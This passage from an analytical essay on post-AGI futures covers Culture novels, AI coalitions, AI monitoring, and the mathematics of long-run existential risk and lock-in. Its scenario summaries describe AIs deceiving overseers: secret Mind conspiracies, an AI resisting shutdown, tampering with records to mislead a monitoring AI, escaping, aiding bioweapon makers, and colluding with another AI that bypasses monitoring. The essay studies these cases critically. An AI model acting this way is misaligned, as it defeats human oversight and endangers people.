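Banks also shows Minds escaping one another's notice. In *Excession* (1996), a group of them secretly manipulates the Affront, a systematically cruel species, into seizing Culture warships, to create an excuse for a war that would end the cruelty. The conspirators believe they are doing good, so they would probably have passed a check for obviously defective Minds. Minds in the novel may also hide the discovery of entire civilisations from each other.

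In *Look to Windward*, an attack on one of the Culture's Minds nearly succeeds. The Culture has caused a civil war among another species, the Chelgrians, by interfering in their politics. A bereaved Chelgrian officer comes to an Orbital to destroy the Mind at its centre. The plotters have blanked part of his memory so that the Mind can't read the plan in his thoughts, and he places the weapon. The Mind knows about the plot only because one of the plotters is a Culture spy. It suspects that the officer's unknown backers were other Culture Minds, who thought the Culture was growing complacent, but it can't trace them. The Culture takes revenge on a Chelgrian priest and his immediate accomplices.

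Boucher and McAvan object on political grounds, focusing on Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which they describe as superintelligences "doing evil to cause good". They worry that it gives technology executives a flattering picture of unelected power. Referenda don't answer this objection, because people can't vote on plots they don't know about.

### Why a coalition might hold

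Real AIs might not share the Minds' good nature, so a more general argument relies on self-interest. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* (Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5, 2026) proposes coalitions of people and AIs in which even a very strong member does better by cooperating than by attacking.

As an invented example, suppose five equally strong AIs each get 10 units of resources while they cooperate. One of them considers attacking a neighbour. If the attack works, it takes the neighbour's share and has 20. If the other members stop it, it loses everything. With a 10 per cent chance of success, it can expect

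0.1 × 20 = 2,

which is much worse than 10. Attacking would pay only if the chance of success were above one half.

Now suppose one AI has a weapon that can destroy the other four before they respond, leaving it with all 50 units. The threat of punishment no longer deters it, because nobody would survive to carry it out. The attack is worthwhile even if the weapon is unreliable, as long as its chance of success is above 20 per cent. At 30 per cent, the attacker can expect 15 units.

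Suspicion makes this worse. If several members might have such weapons, and each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that another will strike first, cooperation is worth only 7 units to each of them. A 14 per cent chance of success is then enough to justify attacking.

Ammann and her AI co-author accept that a decisive advantage of this kind would break the coalition. They guess that the world favours defence, partly because space is so large that expanding elsewhere may take fewer resources than fighting. They write that "there may not be much anyone can do" if the world favours attack.

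A commenter on their essay was less fatalistic, and thought the members could build many defenses without frightening anyone if they could prove to each other that these were purely defensive, even where attack took somewhat fewer resources than defense. The commenter thought the members would have to agree not to develop weapons that nobody can defend against, or else accept a central authority, which would bring back the guardian.

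The example also has only one coalition. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a coalition facing a lone defector is the easy case, and that writers have said much less about several coalitions with incompatible values.

### When the AIs make their own deal

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes one such future in detail. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

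Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent, a Chinese company, tells its own AI to study the copy carefully. But DeepCent's AI is also misaligned. It bypasses the company's monitoring and joins forces with Agent-4.

The American government orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other. Over a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to design. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has ever done. The human experts find the results ambiguous but judge that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, and the president has it shut down.

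By then, copies of Agent-4 have escaped. It publishes its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. It also helps terrorist groups start making viruses. Even so, it and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent.

So they contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave the Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it wants to avoid the deaths, so it agrees and tells the White House. Nearly everyone else hears only about an arms control treaty. To enforce it, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres and laboratories, until a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, takes over.

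Two misaligned AIs could trade a small chance of getting everything for a fairly secure claim to most of space. They can get such good terms because the other side cares about casualties and they don't. So a balance of power between good and bad AIs may favour the bad ones, even when they are weaker.

The scenario's author tried an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems, so the world of competing AIs still ends up with a single enforcer. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in his group's war games.

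*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes a related argument against relying on misaligned AIs to keep each other in check. One reply is that AIs with different goals have no more in common with each other than with people, so some might prefer human allies. *The Polarity Problem* compares people in this position to small states, which often gain influence by joining alliances. But small states can usually follow the negotiations, whereas people might have to trust an AI's account of them.

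### Barak's case for competition

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026, Barak argues for keeping power spread out. He thinks a future controlled by AI or a few unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off. He is therefore wary of plans that give more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition among AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a few users. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks.

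Barak doesn't want AIs to prevent abuses of power by acting on their own conscience. He believes Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he wouldn't want an AI to make that kind of decision. An AI inside a classified system also sees too little of the world to know whether an order is part of a coup. He thinks AI "should serve humanity, not lead it", a standard the Culture doesn't meet no matter how kind its Minds are.

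He would use AI as a monitor instead. People can let an AI read secret files and then erase its memory, and officials can't hide wrongdoing from it by handing over huge numbers of documents. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. He argues that if good actors have far more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely, defence could gain the advantage in many areas, though he is less sure about biology.

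The plan depends on monitors that don't conspire with the AIs they watch. Barak thinks today's models meet this condition. They cheat, disobey and make things up, but their failures are related to the task in front of them, and they don't appear to pursue a hidden goal of their own. He calls this bounded misalignment. Suppose each monitor catches a dangerous action 70 per cent of the time. Three independent monitors would catch

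1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97 per cent

of such actions, while three that were conspiring with the culprit would report none. Barak admits that more capable models might start to scheme, and wants developers to look for signs of it throughout training. DeepCent's AI in the competing-AIs scenario is just the sort of monitor that would defeat his plan.

### Shared faults, private attackers and private places

AI monitors can fail together without conspiring. If developers train their AIs on similar data with similar methods, the AIs may all overlook the same new weapon. If the nine AIs in the example are either all good or all bad, the chance of a good majority falls from 98 to 80 per cent, the same as with a single guardian. Competition between companies should produce more variety, but the AI Futures Project scenario's author points out that variety makes both a good AI and a bad one more likely to appear.

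A balance of power also works better against governments than against individuals. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is considering using an American AI for something illegal. He may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he has a lot to lose if the AI's owner might detect him and expose the whole operation. Peace is worth nothing to somebody who wants everyone dead, however, so in the payoff example any chance of success would make an attack worthwhile. The AIs would have to stop such a person before the attack.

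To do that, they would need to see what he was doing, even if he was using a downloaded model in a private laboratory. Barak accepts that people must give up some privacy, and he doubts that companies should promise to keep no record of what people ask an AI that can help make biological weapons. His compromise, much like Drexler's, is to let only AI monitors see the data and to strictly limit how long anyone keeps it.

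Using several AIs could make this kind of inspection more trustworthy. If AIs from rival countries examined the same laboratory, no single AI could easily invent a threat or conceal a real one. But they would all need access, and a laboratory with the legal right to refuse a single guardian AI could also refuse a group of inspectors.

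## How a small yearly risk adds up

None of the protections described so far is perfect. Surveillance misses some plotters, filters don't reach every building, and AIs that watch one another may all overlook a private laboratory. The small danger that remains may hardly matter in a depiction of 2045, but it matters more over the thousands or even millions of years that many writers hope civilization will last.

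### A constant rate

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. If the rate stays at *r*, a civilization has a 1 − *r* chance of getting through any one year. To last *t* years it has to do this *t* times in a row, so its chance of survival is

(1 − *r*)^*t* ≈ e^(−*rt*).

The approximation works well when *r* is small. The average time until catastrophe is 1/*r* years, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six.

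In the earlier example of a million people able to attempt an attack, a protective system that stopped 99 per cent of otherwise successful attacks left a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, civilization has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten million.

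A constant yearly risk also means that past survival doesn't make the future any safer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to AI systems, compares this to radioactive decay, where the median remaining lifespan never changes. A world with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent that has already lasted 5,000 years still has even odds of ending within the next 690.

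The formula gives the chance that no catastrophe happens at all. But civilization might recover from a plague that killed 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and last long afterwards. For very long futures, the most important rate is that of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of what humanity could have become.

### A falling rate

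Now suppose that the rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every century. When the rate changes over time, the sum of all the yearly rates replaces *rt* in the formula. If the rate falls smoothly, that sum is

0.001 × 100/ln 2 ≈ 0.144,

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.144), or about 87 per cent. Half of the total risk comes in the first century.

Catastrophe can also be certain even if the yearly rate never stops falling. Suppose the rate drops to half its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on. The chance of survival is 79 per cent after 1,000 years and 40 per cent after a million. But the sum of the yearly rates grows without limit, so the chance of surviving for ever is zero. It is also zero if the rate halves every century until it reaches one in a million and then stays there.

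A civilization can therefore last indefinitely only if its yearly risk falls fast enough that the sum over all future years stays finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this condition to catastrophes that people cause, so a civilization that "survives" in its analysis may still end from natural causes.

### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the yearly risk, and this uncertainty changes the forecast. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent a year. Civilization would almost certainly fail within 1,000 years at the higher rate and would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving at the lower one, so its overall chance of surviving is 45 per cent. Using the average rate of about 0.5 per cent would wrongly put that chance at only 0.6 per cent. Over long periods, the forecast depends almost entirely on how likely the lowest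 rate is.

Survival is also evidence that the rate is low. In this example, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50 per cent to 73 per cent after a century without catastrophe, and to 99 per cent after five centuries. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer in future. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that it can appear even when the hazard rate is constant or rising, as long as people are uncertain how high the rate is.

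Dorsch's blog post, also called *The Lindy Effect*, gives a standard formula for this kind of learning. If a gamma distribution with parameters α and β describes people's beliefs about the rate, surviving *t* years changes β to β + *t*, so the expected rate falls from α/β to α/(β + *t*). With α = 1 and β = 1,000, the expected rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves after 1,000 years of survival. This can happen without the world becoming any safer, because people may only have learned that it was safer than they thought.

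History so far provides little evidence about the size of the yearly risk. Civilization has survived 81 years since the first atomic bombs. The chance of that would be 44 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 per cent and 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. No such record exists for a world with cheap superintelligence.

### Natural and human-made risks

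Humans have survived natural dangers for much longer, at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that if asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping humans out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

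Only a species that has survived can do this calculation, which could bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tested how large this bias could be. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survived long enough to do science would mostly be those that learned it unusually early, so they would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction would be much larger if science always took nearly 200,000 years or more to develop, but they find that implausible.

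These limits don't apply to dangers that earlier humans never faced. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would still have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

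In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at 1 in 6. He put natural risks at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 for misaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are not completely objective and are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude".

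Ord gave no new figures in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, saying that none of the risks had moved far enough to change such rough numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and noted that funding for work on arms control had collapsed. He saw both good and bad signs for pandemics and AI. Covid vaccines had arrived within a year, for example, but Britain and America spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

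A risk of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18 per cent a year. If it never changed, civilization would have a 16 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Hopeful depictions assume that the leading AI is safe. If that removed all of the 1 in 10 risk from misaligned AI and changed nothing else, about 1 in 14 per century would remain, assuming the risks are independent. The chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only 46 per cent. But a superintelligence would change the other risks too, perhaps raising some and lowering others.

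### The dispute over the time of perils

Amodei begins *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer who may meet aliens says that if she could ask them only one question, it would be how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Sagan called this stage the time of perils, and hoped that some civilizations get through it and are then safe.

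Ord dates humanity's dangerous period from the first atomic test in 1945. He expects it to last no more than a few centuries, because people will either be destroyed or learn enough self-control to reach existential security, his term for a lasting state of low risk. The arithmetic supports such a limit. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of getting through five centuries is 40 per cent, but the chance of getting through twenty is under 3 per cent.

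The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the hope that the risk will later fall needs more support than it has. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise.

Thorstad mainly argues against the belief that preventing existential catastrophe is overwhelmingly valuable. He imagines a risk of 20 per cent per century and a measure that cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the danger lasts two centuries and then drops to 0.1 per cent per century, the measure is worth as much as 16 extra centuries of human life, but if the danger lasts twenty centuries, it is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably be destroyed later anyway. He compares this to someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, who has good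 reason to spend heavily on safety if the danger lasts only a weekend but much less reason if it lasts all year.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he says they give few details of how this would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Greater unity, for example, would make governments care about more people. But two countries already contain over 15 per cent of humanity each, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either one. An increase of that size is a poor reason to expect a risk of 20 per cent per century to fall to 0.1 per cent or lower. He also doubts that space settlement would help soon enough.

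In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period. This is a large omission here, because many depictions rely on that argument. The EA Forum's *time of perils* lists reasons for this view from the researcher Carl Shulman, including that AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Such police would need the right goals from the start and would have to keep them. Thorstad doesn't show that the risk will stay high, but he is right that anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

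### Whether wealth buys safety

Economists have offered the most exact explanation. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), proposed a model in which richer societies spend more on safety, and he and Philip Trammell later rebuilt it. In the 2024 version, the hazard rate is

δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and *k* is a constant. Better technology raises the danger, and giving up some consumption for safety lowers it.

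A planner weighs consumption against safety. As people get richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and value staying alive more. At first the planner accepts dangerous technologies because people badly need the goods those technologies produce. Later the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls a "pivot to safety". The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have proposed a similar one for pollution.

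For the rate to fall fast enough, three conditions have to hold:

- β must be greater than α. If people kept their consumption fixed and spent all the gains from new technology on safety, the rate would then fall.
- Extra consumption must lose its value quickly. Economists measure this with a number, γ, which has to be greater than 1, so that each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the last one did. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls only in proportion to 1/*t*, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
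- The planner must choose the best policy, at least by the standards of people who care somewhat less about the future than the present.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with 2 per cent growth, γ = 1.5 and a hazard rate of about 0.1 per cent today. The rate rises until around 2050 and then falls, eventually halving about every 170 years. In this example, the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent.

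Trammell and Aschenbrenner also conclude that faster progress usually makes long-term survival more likely, because civilization spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. In the illustration, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. Halting progress would keep the yearly risk at today's level for ever, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. In the abstract of a newer version (2025), they write that the growth rate that minimises risk "may easily be high".

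If AI made technology grow ten times as fast from today, and safety policy sped up just as much, the model's total remaining risk would fall by at least 90 per cent and the chance of survival would rise to at least 96 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, so faster technology can turn a finite total risk into an infinite one. Nielsen worries about much the same situation, in which institutions don't keep up with discovery.

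Developing technology faster may not reduce the risk if the danger comes from discovering technologies rather than having them, as in Bostrom's urn, where each draw is a new discovery. If every draw carries a fixed risk, drawing faster only brings the same risks sooner, and stopping would be safer.

Thorstad doubts that real governments would behave like the planner. Every country benefits from a safer world, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. He also objected that in the 2020 model the danger came from consumption instead of technology, but the 2024 version largely fixes this, because technology raises the rate directly.

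A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they can fear this however rich they are. Wealth would therefore do little about a "safe first strike", where each side is afraid of being second, or about Nielsen's dominant recipes, which defeat every defence. If one of those recipes became public, β might no longer be greater than α, because no amount of spending would buy safety.

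Other economic models are less favourable to growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find cases in which people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all, according to the economist and politician Andrew Leigh's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

### How little one good decade proves

Leigh suggests asking how each new technology affects the hazard rate as well as productivity. Readers could ask the same of a depiction, but most depictions include little that would help answer the question. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a given decade has about a 90 per cent chance of passing without a catastrophe, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years is only about 1 in 23,000. A cheerful description of life in the 2040s is therefore compatible with either a safe world or one that will probably end within a century or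 two.

Even a real decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. Such a decade is only about 1.1 times as likely if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year as it is if the risk is 1 per cent. It would take roughly 250 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower rate by ten to one. An imagined decade is no evidence, because the writer chose a world that survived, as the Future of Life Institute's contest required entrants to do.

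The longer a depicted world is supposed to last, the lower its rate has to be:

| Period | Yearly rate that gives a 90 per cent chance of survival |
|---|---|
| The contest's timeline, 2022 to 2045 | 1 in 220 |
| The 200 years of Goertzel's AI Nanny | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million |

A system good enough for the contest would therefore need to be more than 40 times better to protect a world for 1,000 years, and more than 40,000 times better to protect it for a million.

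Authors could tell readers more about the hazard rate by including attacks that failed. In Buterin's scene set in 2042, people face a new virus after defences have helped to stop two earlier outbreaks. Suppose a world has three such outbreaks every twenty years, any of which could end civilization, and its defences fail against one in a hundred. Its hazard rate is then 0.15 per cent a year, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 22 per cent. If its defences improved steadily, with their failure rate halving every century, its chance of lasting for ever would be about 81 per cent.

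## What could bring the yearly risk close to zero

For defences to fail half as often each century as in the one before, people have to keep improving them for as long as civilization lasts. Ord calls the goal of reaching a lasting low level of risk "existential security". Proposals for achieving it range from better institutions to settling other star systems.

### Institutions that keep the risk falling

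*What is existential security* collects Ord's main passages on the subject from *The Precipice*. He writes that people must escape the immediate dangers and build safeguards that protect later generations. He treats the total risk as a budget that all generations share and nobody can refill.

In Ord's example, the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and falls by a tenth in each later one, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on. The chance of never having an existential catastrophe is then about 90.5 per cent. The decline is gentle, as the risk takes about 660 years to halve. Getting the risk down to 1 per cent per century in the first place is much harder. Ord estimates the risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, which is more than the total risk across all centuries in this example.

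The yearly risk doesn't have to keep falling if it gets low enough. *What is existential security* points out that at 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be only about 1 per cent.

Ord thinks the risk may keep falling without ever more effort, because an institution that learns to manage existential risk protects later centuries as well as its own. But such an institution would have to outlast almost everything people have built. If the improvements in his example stopped after ten centuries, the risk would stay at about 0.35 per cent per century, and civilization would last another 29,000 years on average. Funding the institution would also become harder to justify if it prevented every catastrophe, because the public would have none to remember.

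### When there is nothing left to discover

Ord also suggests that new dangers may eventually stop appearing. A society reaches technological maturity when it has discovered practically every major technology it ever could. William MacAskill, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that inventions would then stop disrupting the existing order. Superintelligent planners would also make fewer mistakes, and could predict and manage almost any natural disaster.

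A civilization first has to survive discovering the dangerous technologies that remain. Suppose there are 100, and each has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilization when it appears. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance instead, the chance of surviving them all is about 90 per cent.

Technological maturity also removes only the risk of surprises. In terms of Bostrom's urn, people would have drawn every ball but still couldn't put any back. Society would have to police knowledge indefinitely to protect itself from Nielsen's dominant recipes for ruin. It could suppress whole branches of science, but then it would never be fully mature and would have to stop anyone from reopening those branches. If it explored them anyway, it would have to keep the recipes from billions of people.

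Bostrom sets *Deep Utopia* after these problems, supposing that people have developed superintelligence safely, govern it well and have reached technological maturity. MacAskill, in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, says the book explores what could give people's lives meaning when nobody needs them to work, make discoveries or keep civilization going. Something else must then be keeping civilization going, so good government, more than maturity, protects this utopia from the weapons that a mature technology could make. Assuming good government is fair in a book about meaning, but it means the book isn't evidence that maturity brings safety.

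### Values that never wear out

Governments change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this source of change. They conclude that institutions run by AGI could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

MacAskill summarises how a dominant power might do it:

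1. It writes a constitution, which can be very complicated, and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. It makes all military and police robots obey the constitution too. They refer disputes to the AGI, and watch for anyone building robots that don't obey.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

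Copying is very effective against random damage. Suppose each stored copy of the values has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year, independently of the others. Once a year, the system compares the copies and replaces any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With nine it is about 1 in 80 million, and with 21 it is about 1 in 3 × 10^16, so we could expect the values to outlast the stars. Comparing copies doesn't help if the original was wrong, because every copy contains the same mistake.

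MacAskill thinks two countries could enforce a treaty without a world government by building it into all their military and police AIs, as long as each could verify the other's AIs. That would take a much better understanding of AI than people have today. In *AI 2027*, the inspectors could confirm which AI was running on the chips but not what its goals were.

Reloading the original AGI raises another difficulty. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But Madison would have to learn a great deal before he could say how free speech applies to a mind that can copy itself a million times. An AGI from 10,000 years ago might likewise misjudge a new case unless it first learned what had changed since its time, and somebody would then have to check whether the learning had altered its values.

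The greatest objection is that all of this would also work with bad values. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Caplan thought totalitarian regimes were weakest when power passed to a successor, and this regime would never need one. It might not need terror either, because its ruler could design new minds that approve of it.

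Nobody would have to plan such a regime in full from the start. A government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also notes that some of the means, such as widespread surveillance, would help prevent catastrophes like the release of a bioweapon. A government could therefore take the early steps for good reasons.

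### A waypoint instead of a destination

MacAskill proposes that, before choosing a final society, we aim for a "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on course for a very good future even if nobody knows what that future looks like. He compares this to teenagers who don't know what they want to do in life but can tell that a good education will help. One version is the long reflection, a safe and stable period in which people would debate what a good future is. He provisionally lists what a viatopia needs, including very little catastrophic risk, many open options, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement.

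The formal definition requires less safety. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 40 per cent chance of destroying itself would therefore qualify if it were otherwise certain to reach that outcome. MacAskill clearly wants something safer, and *Why viatopia is important* quotes him describing it as plausibly a state in which "existential risk is very low". But the formal definition doesn't include that condition, so low risk would have to be achieved separately.

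Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to keep options open, but warns that many of them may prove misguided. Governments could buy military AI from several providers, so that no leader can secretly make all of it loyal to them personally. They could delay claims to resources in space. New laws and institutions could also expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

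Expiry dates suit decisions that people may come to regret, such as which rights to give AIs, but not a ban on making mirror bacteria. If such a ban came up for renewal every 20 years, and each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of passing, the ban would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 200 years and an 8 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. It might be better for a few bans to continue unless a very large majority repeals them.

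However, even a short list of permanent bans needs a permanent enforcer. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, waypoints assume, among other things, that institutions can keep options open without creating new lock-in themselves. MacAskill himself warns that a few minimal global norms could lead to much more thorough control over time. So a waypoint can probably be both open and safe only if its enforcer stays within a narrow mandate, which is one of the hardest things to guarantee about an AI guardian.

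A waypoint doesn't have to last for ever, so it can tolerate a higher yearly risk than a final utopia. MacAskill thinks superintelligence could make the period of reflection fairly short. A waypoint that lasts a century has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if the yearly risk is about 1 in 950, which is far easier to achieve than the rate needed for a million years. But the society that follows will need its own protection. A reader of MacAskill's essay suggested that society should keep its options open permanently. If it did, the waypoint would have to be as safe as any final utopia.

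### Spreading through space

Humanity could also survive by living in so many places that no disaster reaches them all. Suppose there are ten self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of destruction per century, and the survivors always rebuild any that are destroyed. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is 0.01^10, or 10^−20.

If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance per century of something that destroys all ten settlements together, the total risk becomes 0.1 per cent. That is 10^17 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. With two settlements, the risk of both failing separately would be only 0.01 per cent, so the other eight add very little protection. Spreading out still helps, because a single settlement facing both dangers would have a risk of about 1.1 per cent.

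Distance between planets protects well against asteroids and volcanoes. Ord counts the risks of disease, war and tyranny as partly shared between planets. He thinks two dangers, misaligned AI and vacuum decay, would almost certainly reach every planet. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at about the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

In *Security Among The Stars*, Christopher Lankhof argues that settling space can make humanity considerably safer at a manageable cost, if done right. The political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres think it could make humanity less safe. According to *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Torres argues that the distances would prevent any federation of planets from keeping the peace. Deudney expects weapons so powerful that the solar system would resemble the Polynesian islands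 "with hydrogen bombs".

*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that distance also makes war slow and mostly pointless. Bolivia and Bhutan don't fight each other, presumably because they have so little contact. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and might refuse all communication in case it carried a hostile AI or a dangerous ideology. This argument is plausible for distant stars but less so for the solar system. A commenter pointed out that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably destroy a fragile colony too.

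*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) makes a stronger case against going further. Stone argues that some technologies might let someone in a single star system destroy a galaxy, such as self-copying machines that hunt down civilizations, or deliberately triggered vacuum decay. If so, each new settlement is another place where somebody could start the catastrophe, perhaps to end terrible suffering elsewhere.

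Ord replied to Stone with a simple model in which each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors resettle the planets that fail.

| Settled planets | Chance that all fail separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
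| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 63% | 63% |

With these numbers, which Ord chose arbitrarily, six planets are safest. With 100 billion settled systems, each system's chance of destroying the galaxy would have to be about one in ten trillion per century to keep the total risk to 1 per cent per century. Ord suggests that most settlements might have to lack the means to destroy the galaxy. For example, their people could live with simple technology, or in virtual worlds from which they can't affect anything outside.

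Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until there is a system of government that could prevent such a catastrophe. That government would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, know every way one could happen, see everything relevant that anyone does, and be strong enough to stop it. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid. Stone admits that some of these conditions "basically describe God".

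Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, is less worried. He expects an advanced civilization to spot and destroy hostile self-copying machines before they become too strong. His best guess is that defence has the advantage in space, because a small, distant target can evade a laser by moving unpredictably. He takes vacuum decay more seriously, though he notes that physicists think it is more likely to be possible in principle than to be something anyone could trigger.

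If defence does prove stronger than attack, conquest would be rare, but whoever first claimed a star system might keep it forever. That would protect cruel rulers as well as peaceful communities. The case for a few independent settlements therefore seems good, but the case for settling a galaxy depends on physics nobody knows yet.

### Who does the watching

Finnveden and another commenter suggest that AI monitors could travel with the settlers and enforce the law. Messages take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so each monitor would have to act without asking Earth. Settling the galaxy safely would require a monitor in every star system, unless technology that could destroy a galaxy is impossible or out of the settlers' reach.

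Most of the other mechanisms also depend on a guardian or surveillance. An AGI that enforces a constitution is a guardian by definition, and needs the right goals from the start. At technological maturity, someone must still control dangerous knowledge, and at a waypoint, someone must enforce the few permanent bans. Ord's institutions could provide some protection without a guardian or surveillance, through measures such as clean air and stockpiled respirators, but not against weapons that defeat every defence. A handful of isolated settlements could survive a disaster on Earth without a common guardian.

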